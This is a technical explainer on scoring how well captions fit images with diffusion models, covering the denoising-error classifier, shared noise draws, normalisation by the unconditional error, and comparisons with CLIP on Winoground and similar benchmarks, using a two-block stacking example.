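# Testing whether diffusion-model matching scores distinguish how objects are arranged

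## How a diffusion model scores a caption against an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures from written descriptions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the description. Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen are well-known examples. Without further training, the same network can also score how well a caption fits an existing picture. A program adds noise to the picture, runs the network with the caption as input to estimate that noise, and measures the error in the estimate. The estimate should be better when the caption fits. The resulting number is a *matching score*, and a diffusion model that chooses among captions in this way is a *diffusion classifier*.

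A photograph shows a red toy block resting on a blue one, and a scorer must choose between two captions, "a red block on a blue block" and "a blue block on a red block". The second is a *hard negative*, a caption that is wrong in only one detail. It is especially hard to reject because both captions use the same seven words and mention one red block and one blue block. Even a scorer that pairs every colour with its object can't tell them apart unless it also detects which block is on top.

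The difference matters a lot if the score serves as a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot arm learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a number that rises when it does well. Programming the reward by hand is laborious, and it would be easier to write the goal as a sentence and use the match between that sentence and camera images as the reward. But a score that depends only on what the scene contains gives both stacks the same reward, so the arm will learn to build the wrong one if it is easier to build.

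### Adding noise and predicting it

Training starts from a picture $x$ and its caption $c$. The training program draws a timestep $t$, usually a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and an array $\epsilon$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, with the same shape as the picture. It then mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls on a fixed schedule from nearly 1 at low timesteps to nearly 0 at high ones. At $t = 50$ the blocks look slightly grainy, and by $t = 950$ they have almost disappeared. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy picture, the timestep and the caption, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise.

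Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture, since the equation can be solved for $x$ once $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ are known. A very noisy input is consistent with many clean pictures, and the guess that minimises squared error is their average. The caption narrows the possibilities. Suppose the noise leaves only two smudges visible, one above the other, with their colours in doubt. Given "a red block on a blue block", a well-trained network should fill in red above and blue below, and its noise estimate will be close to the truth if the caption is correct. Given the reversed caption, it should lean towards blue above, and its estimate will be off in the region the two blocks occupy. The method uses this difference in error to tell the captions apart, which works only if the network has learnt to use word order. The procedure does not guarantee that it has.

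### The latent grid and the route from words to places

Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the picture instead of to the pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed for training. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses a picture and another that restores it. The compressed version, the *latent* $z$, is a small grid of numbers. In Stable Diffusion 2, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. The diffusion model then uses the same equations with $z$ in place of $x$.

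The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so the upper block occupies positions above those of the lower block. Compression therefore preserves the spatial relation on which the two captions differ. Imagen uses no autoencoder and works on raw pixels, with a first stage at only 64 by 64.

The caption takes a different path. A text encoder, which Stable Diffusion borrows from a CLIP model, cuts the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. These vectors enter the denoising network through *cross-attention*. At each layer, every position in the grid produces a query vector, and every token produces a key vector and a value vector. Rombach and colleagues use the standard formula,

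$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each position compares its query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and receives the average of the values under those weights. The position at the top of the stack can thus take in a lot of "red" and little of "blue". *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a method for steering Stable Diffusion through these weights, lists cross-attention layers at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8, so the text enters at coarse scales as well as fine ones.

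The formula's sum over tokens does not depend on their order, so word order can reach the denoising network only if the text encoder has already encoded it in the token vectors. The formula also does not tie a word to the right object. The weights have to learn that, and they sometimes learn a cruder association. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) mapped the attention for the word "carrot" in pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant. The attention settled on the carrot when the prompt mentioned an orange carrot, but moved to the eggplant when the prompt mentioned a purple one.

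### The denoising error and what it has to do with probability

The *denoising error* of a caption is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over timesteps and noise samples:

$$D(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The matching score is its negative, $-D(x,c)$, so that higher means better.

There is a reason beyond intuition to expect this number to track how well a caption fits. What one would like to know is $p(x \mid c)$, the probability density that the model gives to this picture when the caption is $c$. Computing it would mean integrating over every sequence of noisy pictures that could have led to this one, which is out of reach. Diffusion models train on a lower bound instead, a quantity that is guaranteed to lie below $\log p(x \mid c)$. In 2023 Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues,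 in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, wrote the bound as

$$-\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2 - \log p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_1, c)\right] + C,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $x_1$ the picture with the least noise, $w_t$ a weight for each timestep and $C$ a constant that does not depend on the caption. They then simplify. With $T = 1000$ steps the last term in the brackets is small beside the sum, so they drop it. They also set every weight to 1, because Stable Diffusion trained with equal weights and other choices hurt accuracy. What remains is $-D(x,c) + C$, the matching score plus a constant. *DiffImaginE* (2026), which applies the same score to classifying entities by type, gives the general version: under suitable weights the expected error equals the negative of the bound, up to a constant that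 is the same for every class.

From there Bayes' rule leads to a choice of caption. For candidates $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}.$$

If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the priors $p(c_i)$ cancel. For the blocks that is a fair assumption, since nobody who has yet to see the photograph has grounds to bet on either stack. Putting the matching score in place of $\log p(x \mid c_i)$ gives

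$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp\{-D(x,c_i)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{-D(x,c_j)\}}.$$

With two captions, this reduces to $1/(1+\exp\{D(x,c_1)-D(x,c_2)\})$ for the first, which depends only on the difference between the two errors. The constant $C$ cancels, as does anything that makes the image easy or hard to denoise regardless of caption. This cancellation happens when choosing among captions for one fixed image (*caption selection*), but not when comparing two images under one caption.

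The probabilities should not be taken very seriously. The weights that make the expression a true lower bound are not all equal to 1. A lower bound can also be tight for one caption and loose for another, so the caption with the better bound may not have the higher likelihood. Li and colleagues also chose between squared and absolute error for each dataset, though only squared error follows from the theory. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023), which developed the same idea at about the same time, describes the loss as a proxy for the likelihood, and that seems accurate. The derivation explains why the method ought to work, but only tests can settle whether it ranks captions correctly on a particular kind of detail.

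### The diffusion classifier, step by step

The procedure of Li and colleagues, applied to the photograph of the blocks, goes like this:

1. Encode the photograph once, which gives the latent $z$.
2. Draw a timestep $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and a noise array $\epsilon$.
3. Mix them into the noisy latent $z_t$.
4. Run the network on $z_t$ with "a red block on a blue block" and record the squared error. Run it on the very same $z_t$ with "a blue block on a red block" and record that error too.
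5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the errors for each caption, and choose the caption with the lowest average.

The network estimates the noise once for each caption and random draw, and the program discards each estimate after measuring its error. None of these steps generates a picture.

Implementations differ mostly in how they choose the draws. Li and colleagues compared several strategies and found that spreading timesteps evenly over the whole range did best as the number of trials grew, better than taking many noise samples at a few favoured timesteps. Fathi and colleagues use 50 evenly spread timesteps. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) uses 30, each with a fixed noise sample. Clark and Jaini measure the error in the recovered image instead of the noise. At a given timestep, the two errors differ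 only by a fixed factor, $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, so this change only reweights the timesteps.

### Why every caption gets the same noise

Step 4 makes the method usable by testing every caption with the same timesteps and noise samples. This matters because the denoising error depends far more on the timestep and noise sample than on the caption. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of a Great Pyrenees and the prompts "Great Pyrenees dog" and "Samoyed dog", both large white breeds. They took four noise samples and computed the error at every timestep. The error for a fixed prompt varied widely between noise samples, but the difference in error between the two prompts was far steadier. They report that without shared draws, even thousands of samples cannot reliably separate the classes.

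The statistics are those of any paired comparison. If $A$ and $B$ are the errors of the two captions on one draw, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If the two captions are scored with separate noise samples, the covariance between their scores is zero, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Using the same noise samples for both captions cancels most of that variance, because a sample that is hard to denoise under one caption is also hard under the other, which makes the covariance large.

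An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. The photograph has the red block on top, and both captions use the same four draws.

| Draw (invented errors) | "red on blue" | "blue on red" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 318 | 8 |
| 2 | 274 | 276 | 2 |
| 3 | 341 | 346 | 5 |
| 4 | 295 | 304 | 9 |
| Average | 305 | 311 | 6 |

The errors in each column span about 70 points, more than ten times the gap between the averages, but the right caption has the lower error on all four draws. Comparing the captions draw by draw gives an average difference of 6, with a standard error of about 1.6. Treating the columns as two unrelated samples would raise the standard error to about 20, so a difference of 6 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1.6 would then take about 160 times as many draws.

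Using different noise draws for each caption can also produce the wrong answer. Suppose the correct caption got draws 1 and 3, and the reversed caption got draws 2 and 4. Their averages would be 325.5 and 290, and the classifier would choose the reversed caption by a wide margin only because its noise was easier.

Measurements suggest savings of the same order. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Clark and Jaini found that Imagen needed roughly 100 times fewer samples when it used the same noise for every class.

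The probabilities from Bayes' rule deserve little trust because they depend on how the error is scaled. With the invented numbers, a difference of 6 gives the correct caption a probability of 99.8 per cent. But many programs report the average error per number in the latent instead of the total. A Stable Diffusion 2 latent holds 16,384 numbers, so the difference shrinks to about 0.0004 and the probability to 50.01 per cent, although the same caption still wins. Differences that small can also be lost to rounding. Most code runs these models in 16-bit arithmetic, and Jeong and colleagues had to convert the errors to 32-bit numbers because different captions could otherwise end up with identical values.

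### Pruning and running costs

Each candidate caption needs its own pass through the network on each draw, so the computation grows with the number of candidates. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, still lists this as a drawback. The usual remedy is to drop unlikely candidates early. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, Li and colleagues try every breed 25 times, keep the five with the lowest average error, and try those another 225 times. This takes roughly 2,000 passes, compared with 9,250 if every breed were tried 250 times.

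Clark and Jaini instead use a paired t-test to decide which classes to discard. Once each class has at least 20 scores, the program compares each one with the current leader and discards it if the p-value is below 0.002. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, this reduced computation by a factor of 8 to 10 beyond the saving from shared noise.

The method is slow. Classifying one Pets image took Li and colleagues 18 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and classifying one image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, took about 1,000 seconds. Clark and Jaini conclude that their method is not a practical classifier and value it mainly as a way to study what diffusion models have learnt.

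The two-block example takes less computation. With only two captions, there is nothing to prune, and 50 shared draws require 100 passes, which take a little under a second at the speed of the Pets experiment. That is negligible for a single photograph, but scoring a million camera images to give an agent a reward for each would take about ten days on the same card. Newer hardware, smaller pictures and parallel processing would all reduce that time. Li and colleagues estimate that halving the width and height of the picture makes scoring at least four times faster.

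### Turning Stable Diffusion 3 into a noise predictor

Newer models do not predict noise directly. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, train with *flow matching*. Here the timestep runs from 0 to 1, and the noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent $x_0$ and the noise:

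$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, an estimate of the direction from picture to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$. That looks like a different quantity, but it contains the same information. Write $v$ for the true velocity and substitute $x_0 = \epsilon - v$ into the line above:

$$z_t = (1-t)(\epsilon - v) + t\,\epsilon = \epsilon - (1-t)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v.$$

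Replacing the true velocity with the network's prediction gives a noise estimate, $\epsilon_\theta = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$. The diffusion classifier then runs as before, using the same random draws for every caption and choosing the caption with the lowest average squared error. Jeong and colleagues were the first to do this, with SD3-m, the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3. The method carries over to other models of the family, since *ConceptAttention* (2025) gives the same noise-prediction form of the loss for Flux, another widely used image generator.

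Converting the velocity prediction into a noise estimate changes how much each timestep counts. The squared error in the noise equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake counts for a hundredth of what it does in the velocity loss, and as $t$ approaches 1, the noise estimate approaches the noisy latent itself, whatever the caption. Weighting the noise error equally across timesteps therefore differs from the weighting used in the original training. Jeong and colleagues nevertheless got better classification with equal weights than with SD3's own.

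Stable Diffusion 3 also replaces cross-attention, in which image positions draw on fixed text vectors, with attention over a single sequence of text tokens and image positions. Each can attend to the other, so the text vectors can change in response to the image. The form of the score stays the same, because the model still takes a noisy latent and a caption and returns a noise estimate.

### How CLIP scores the same pair

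The usual yardstick for a diffusion classifier is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a *contrastive model*. It has two separate networks, one that turns an image into a vector $f(x)$ and one that turns a caption into a vector $g(c)$ of the same length. Its score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

CLIP's training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. One network processes only the image and the other only the caption, and their outputs are combined only in a dot product. Because each input is encoded separately, comparing 1,000 images with 1,000 captions takes just 2,000 encoder runs and some multiplication. A diffusion classifier would need to score a million pairs, with dozens of passes for each.

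The drawback is that one vector has to represent the whole scene. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this cannot work in general. The vector for a picture of two objects should be close to the vector of each object and far from those of all other objects. Given that the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one. A red car should stay close to "car" in general, so its vector is the car's vector plus a small push in the direction of "red". Adding the vectors for a red car and a black ball then combines car, ball, red and black. A black car and a red ball give the same four terms and therefore the same vector. The sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, so the scene is reduced to an unordered list of concepts, or a "bag of words". Kang and colleagues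 derive a similar contradiction for spatial relations.

The proof concerns an idealised CLIP, in which "red" shifts every object's vector in the same way apart from random disturbance, though the real CLIP is less regular. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had CLIP choose between captions such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three sets of synthetic images, which is close to guessing. They then trained linear classifiers to identify a given object's colour from the image vectors alone or the text vectors alone, and these were right at least 95 per cent of the time. Both kinds of vector therefore contain information about which object has which colour, but the cosine between them does not reflect it. A single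 linear transformation of the text vectors recovered part of this information. Kang and colleagues seem to describe the score's behaviour correctly but to overstate their claim about what the vectors contain.

That rescue may not extend to the blocks, where both captions pair the same colours with the same objects and differ only in order. Garg and Shani (2026) ran a test much closer to this case in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They swapped the two nouns in captions like "cat on mat" and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the swapped versions using CLIP's final text vector. The classifier was right 57.4 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. Even that score may overstate how well the vector encodes order, because the original order is usually more plausible and the classifier could have relied on that. It could not do so with a red and a blue block, where neither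 order is more plausible.

Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from the same family of models, but it doesn't necessarily inherit the problem, because it uses the encoder's output differently. CLIP's score depends on a single vector for the sentence, whereas Stable Diffusion's cross-attention draws on the vectors of all the tokens. Esser and colleagues say they feed token vectors into Stable Diffusion 3 because the single vector keeps only coarse information about the text. Garg and Shani found that the relation word, "on" or "beneath", can be read almost perfectly from its own token's vector but is mostly lost in the sentence vector. But recovering "on" does not show which block is on top, and it cannot distinguish the two captions because both contain it.

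This also affects how to read comparisons between the two kinds of model. Fathi and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open counterpart of CLIP, because the two share a text encoder, and they attribute any difference in results to the scoring method. The encoder's weights are the same in both models, but the two scores use different amounts of its output, and the image sides are trained differently. If Stable Diffusion does better on a reversed caption, the reason may be the denoising or simply its access to every token.

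## Comparing two images under the same caption

Computing a reward means comparing images rather than captions, because the prompt stays fixed while the camera images change. Choosing the image that fits the prompt better is called *image selection*, and the raw matching score is almost useless for it.

### Why the easier picture wins

Whatever makes a photograph hard to denoise cancels between two captions, but not between two photographs. Write $U(x)$ for the *unconditional error*, the denoising error when the network receives an empty caption, and $S(x,c)$ for the amount by which a caption reduces it:

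$$D(x,c) = U(x) - S(x,c)$$

Only $S$ depends on the caption. $U$ depends on the picture alone and can vary a lot from one picture to another. A network can predict the rest of a plain white table from almost any part of it, but it can't reliably predict every pebble in a patch of gravel.

In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023), Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues show the effect with two similar photographs from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The first photograph's caption clearly lowered the error on that photograph, but it lowered the error on the second little more than random captions did. The second photograph was easier to denoise to begin with, though, so it still had the lower error under the first photograph's caption.

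They then ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Winoground, a set of 400 items that each pair two images with two captions made of the same words. The *image score* is the share of items on which a model picks the right image for both captions. Using the raw matching score, the model got 0.25 per cent, which is one item. Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, got zero with the same method and a similar model.

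Guessing would do much better. Two independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time, so chance is 25 per cent. The raw score falls so far below that because its two choices are not independent. For images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with captions $c_1$ and $c_2$, an item counts only if

$$S(x_1,c_1)-S(x_2,c_1) > U(x_1)-U(x_2)$$

and

$$S(x_2,c_2)-S(x_1,c_2) > U(x_2)-U(x_1).$$

The right-hand sides are the same number with opposite signs, so if the two pictures differ much in difficulty, one of the conditions cannot be met. The easier picture then scores better under both captions but is correct for only one, and the item fails. On tests that count each choice separately, the same behaviour gives about 50 per cent and looks like guessing. A network could rank the captions correctly for every image and still get zero on Winoground, so a score near zero is not evidence that it ignores the captions.

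### Subtracting the unconditional error

The remedy follows from asking the right question about probabilities. Suppose a caption $c$ belongs to one of two pictures and the other is an arbitrary picture. If the caption belongs to $x_1$, the density of seeing this pair is $p(x_1 \mid c)\,p(x_2)$. If it belongs to $x_2$, the density is $p(x_2 \mid c)\,p(x_1)$. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\big[\log p(x_1 \mid c) - \log p(x_1)\big] - \big[\log p(x_2 \mid c) - \log p(x_2)\big].$$

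So the program should compare how much more probable the caption makes each picture, and not how probable each picture is. Putting $-D(x,c)$ in place of $\log p(x \mid c)$ and $-U(x)$ in place of $\log p(x)$, as in the derivation for captions, turns each bracket into

$$S(x,c) = U(x) - D(x,c).$$

This is the *normalised score*. Krojer and colleagues, who call their method DiffusionITM, derived it slightly differently. They replaced the sum over candidate captions in Bayes' rule with the error for an empty caption, because averaging over every possible caption should give the probability of the picture alone.

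An example with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does. In photograph R, the red block is on top and the blocks stand on a patterned tablecloth. In photograph B, the blue block is on top and the blocks stand on a plain white table.

| Invented errors | Photograph R | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty caption | 340 | 300 |
| "red on blue" | 330 | 296 |
| "blue on red" | 335 | 291 |
| Normalised score, "red on blue" | 10 | 4 |
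| Normalised score, "blue on red" | 5 | 9 |

Under "red on blue", the raw score wrongly picks B, whose error of 296 is lower than R's 330. It also picks B under "blue on red". The tablecloth makes R about 40 points harder to denoise, while changing the caption moves the error by only 5. The normalised score picks the correct image under both captions, R by 10 to 4 for "red on blue" and B by 9 to 5 for "blue on red".

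Normalising the score takes one extra pass through the network for each image and each draw. The empty caption should get the same noise as the real one, just as competing captions do. The extra pass doesn't help with choosing between two captions for one image, because both have the same $U(x)$ and so the raw and normalised scores always lead to the same choice.

### What normalisation gained

Krojer and colleagues tested both scores on four sets of images, using 250 draws for each pair, and compared them with two CLIP models. In the Flickr30K task, each caption comes with ten similar photographs. ImageCoDe also has ten images for each caption, either separate pictures or neighbouring frames of a video, and people wrote the captions to single out one of them. SVO has two pictures for each caption that differ only in the subject, the verb or the object, such as a person standing at a window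 and a person sitting at one.

| Image selection, % correct | Chance | Raw score | Normalised score | CLIP RN50x64 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 71.9 | 79.9 |
| SVO, verb | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| SVO, subject | 50 | 55.0 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| SVO, object | 50 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| ImageCoDe, pictures | 10 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 69.8 |
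| ImageCoDe, video | 10 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Winoground image score | 25 | 0.25 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 11.25 |

The subtraction raises the score from chance to a useful level on the first six rows. CLIP still does better on every row, though on Winoground the gap to OpenCLIP is only about four items. CLIP's lead on Flickr30K is probably larger than it looks, because Krojer and colleagues used CLIP's vectors to find the ten most similar photographs, which makes the task especially hard for CLIP.

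Winoground is the most relevant row for the blocks, and all three models score below chance on it. The other tasks mostly change *what* a picture shows. A caption about someone sitting fits one SVO picture and not the other, so a scorer can pick the right picture from a list of what is in the scene. On Winoground, both captions use the same words, so they account for much of the same content in a picture.

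Krojer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 draws instead of 250 to save time. Accuracy fell from 61.5 to 46.1 per cent on Flickr30K and from 42.5 to 30.1 per cent on ImageCoDe's separate pictures, so sampling noise matters on those datasets. On Winoground it fell only from 10.2 to 9.0 per cent, so taking more draws doesn't seem to be the way to raise accuracy there.

### The offset that remains

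On Winoground and in the blocks example, the other picture shows the same things in the reversed arrangement. The derivation assumed that the other picture was arbitrary, so an empty caption is the wrong baseline in these cases.

Suppose R is now a close-up in which the blocks fill the frame, while in B they stand at the far end of a table. Any caption about a red and a blue block explains a lot of R and little of B. The normalised scores for R might be 24 for "red on blue" and 20 for "blue on red", and those for B might be 5 and 8. Each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other, but R scores higher than B with both captions. The raw score also favoured one image whatever the caption, but that was because of its plain background, whereas here it is because the blocks are large.

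In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) give an exact condition for this kind of failure. They studied CLIP and SigLIP, another contrastive model, but the algebra holds for any score $s$. Let $a_1$ be the average of the first image's scores under the two captions and $a_2$ the same for the second image. The *offset* is $o = |a_1 - a_2|$. The *margin* combines how far each image's own caption beats the other one:

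$$m = \tfrac12\big[s(x_1,c_1)-s(x_1,c_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[s(x_2,c_2)-s(x_2,c_1)\big]$$

A model picks the right image for both captions exactly when $m > o$. Subtracting $U(x)$ changes the offset but not the margin, because $U(x)$ is the same for both captions. In the first invented example, the subtraction cuts the offset from 39 to 1 and leaves the margin at 5. In the close-up example, the margin is 3.5 and the offset is 15.5 after the subtraction.

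The condition can also be used to estimate how much the remaining offset lowers Stable Diffusion's image score. On Winoground, Krojer and colleagues report a *text score* of 37.5 per cent, the share of items on which the model picks the right caption for both images. Each of those items has a positive margin, so without an offset the model would also have picked the right images. Its image score is only 10.2 per cent. On at least 27 per cent of the items, the model therefore picks the right captions but fails to pick the right images, only because the scores of different images aren't comparable.

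CLIP has the same problem to a similar degree, which explains why it also scores below chance. Anudeep and Poddar found that in 213 of the smallest CLIP model's 355 failed items, the margin was positive but too small to overcome the offset. Across five models, the share was 60 to 64 per cent. CLIP's vectors all have length one, so its score has no equivalent of a picture being easy to denoise. Its offset comes from one image lying closer to the content that both captions share.

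They also tried several corrections. One, similar to the normalised score, compares an image's score for the caption with its scores for a fixed bank of 4,126 other captions, which represents captions in general much as the empty caption does. This raised the image score only from 11.25 to 12.5 per cent. Removing the direction of a prompt that lists the caption's nouns lowered it to 10.25 per cent. Removing the average of the two competing captions raised it to 64.5 per cent, but it also raised chance to 50 per cent, because with the offset gone the two choices are nearly always right or wrong together. The result still suggests that a general baseline isn't enough and that the correction has to involve the specific wrong caption. For the blocks, that would mean subtracting the score for the reversed stack.

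The normalised score removes whatever adds the same amount to the error with and without the caption, such as texture, clutter or an unlucky noise sample. It leaves differences in how much of the picture the shared words explain, which depend on how large, visible and typical the objects are, and in how strongly the network responds to text for a given kind of picture. Object size and background are likely causes of these differences, since Fathi and colleagues found that both affected diffusion classifiers more than their contrastive baseline. A fixed camera and blocks of constant size would keep some of the differences small, but a gripper passing in front of the stack would bring them back.

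### SelfEval's estimate of the likelihood

Rambhatla and Misra of Meta attributed the image score of zero to the lower bound. They argued that its values for two different images aren't comparable, so they set out to estimate the likelihood $p(x \mid c)$ more directly.

Their program adds noise to the picture step by step, which produces a series of ever noisier versions $x_1, \dots, x_T$. It then lets the network denoise $x_T$ all the way back under the caption, which produces a second series, $\bar x_{T-1}, \dots, \bar x_0$. At each step the network predicts a normal distribution for the next, slightly cleaner picture. The program calculates how probable the real picture at that noise level is under this distribution and adds up the logarithms:

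$$\log p(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid \bar x_t, c), \qquad \bar x_T = x_T$$

SelfEval repeats this with fresh noise, usually ten times, and combines the results. Each term is again effectively a squared error, since the logarithm of a normal density falls with the squared distance from its mean. The diffusion classifier starts every measurement from the real picture plus noise, while SelfEval's network keeps working on its own output, so the caption's influence can build up.

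The Winoground results cover models that denoise pixels and models that denoise latents. Some of these models use a CLIP text encoder, and others use T5, a language model trained on text alone.

| Winoground, % | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.00 | 30.25 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 12.75 | 30.75 |
| Raw denoising error, latent model with CLIP text | 0 | 34.00 |
| SelfEval, latent model with CLIP text | 7.25 | 22.75 |
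| SelfEval, pixel model with CLIP text | 14.00 | 17.00 |
| SelfEval, pixel model with T5 text | 12.00 | 28.25 |
| SelfEval, latent model with T5 text | 13.50 | 29.00 |

On the same type of model, SelfEval raises the image score from 0 to 7.25 per cent but lowers the text score from 34.0 to 22.75 per cent, which makes it a poor choice when both scores matter. Krojer and colleagues' subtraction gets a higher image score from a similar model and does not change the text score.

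It isn't clear why SelfEval helps when comparing two images under the same caption. Even a perfect estimate of $p(x \mid c)$ would not solve the problem, because a picture that is probable under any caption would still score higher under both. The published formula converts the likelihood into a probability for the caption by dividing by the number of captions, which does not remove the effect of the picture's own probability.

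Part of the improvement may be noise. Rambhatla and Misra varied the number of repetitions for the latent model with T5, and the image score fell from 17.0 per cent with one repetition to 14.75 with five, 13.5 with ten and 11.25 with twenty. Three random seeds gave image scores between 12.0 and 13.5, so the decline looks too large to be an accident of sampling. Pure guessing would get 25 per cent, so a scorer below that level can improve by becoming more random, even though its estimates are worse. The pixel model with CLIP text fits this explanation, since it has the best image score in the table and the worst text score. Differences of a few points between image scores this low are therefore weak evidence of which model understands arrangement better.

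### The normalised score as mutual information

The normalised score also has an interpretation in information theory, which Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*. Let $\lambda$ be the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise in the noisy picture $x_\lambda$, and let $\hat\epsilon$ be the best possible noise estimate, the one with the lowest average squared error. Then

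$$\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda \mid c)\rVert^2\Big]\,d\lambda.$$

The left-hand side is the *pointwise mutual information* of the picture and the caption. It is positive if the caption makes the picture more probable, zero if the caption leaves its probability unchanged, and negative if the caption makes it less probable. By Bayes' rule it also equals $\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$, so it also measures how much more probable the picture makes the caption. The right-hand side is how much the caption reduces the denoising error. It matches the normalised score except for the weighting, because the integral gives equal weight to equal steps in $\lambda$, whereas the usual average gives equal weight to equal steps in $t$.

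The equation is exact only for a perfect denoiser. *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025) relies on the same assumption when it connects its training loss to mutual information. A real network makes errors both with and without the caption, and the two errors enter the equation with opposite signs. As Kong and colleagues point out, the result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. If a network is unusually bad at denoising some kind of picture without a caption, every caption will seem informative about it.

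Kong and colleagues also propose a second estimator, which measures how far the caption moves the noise estimate:

$$\frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda) - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda \mid c)\rVert^2\Big]\,d\lambda$$

For a perfect denoiser, both estimators have the same average over matching pictures and captions. The second varies less from draw to draw because the random noise $\epsilon$ has dropped out of the squared terms. But they can disagree about a single picture. The second is never negative, and it measures how much the estimate moves, whether or not it moves towards the truth. For example, if a photograph of the red block on top is noisy enough to leave the colours in doubt, the right caption shifts the estimate towards red above and the reversed one shifts it towards blue above. If the shifts are equally large, the second estimator gives both captions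 the same score.

It did better in practice when Kong and colleagues used it to select captions on ARO, a benchmark of captions with rearranged words. It chose the right caption for 69.1 per cent of the relation items, whereas Krojer and colleagues had got 50.0 per cent using the denoising error. This may be because many reversed captions in ARO are absurd, such as a shirt wearing a man, and an absurd caption may move the estimate less. Reversing a caption about two coloured blocks does not make it absurd, so the score would not have that advantage there. The signed version seems safer to use as a reward.

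### Newer generators

The image-selection scores above come from models of 2023 or earlier, and there are few results for later ones. After submitting their paper, Krojer and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the version they had tested. They expected it to score higher, but it scored below Stable Diffusion 2.1 on everything except three ARO tasks. Two images also tied for first place far more often. They ruled out a bug in their code and suggested that generating pictures well and responding to a new prompt on a half-noised picture may be separate abilities. The rounding problem that Jeong and colleagues ran into could also have caused the ties.

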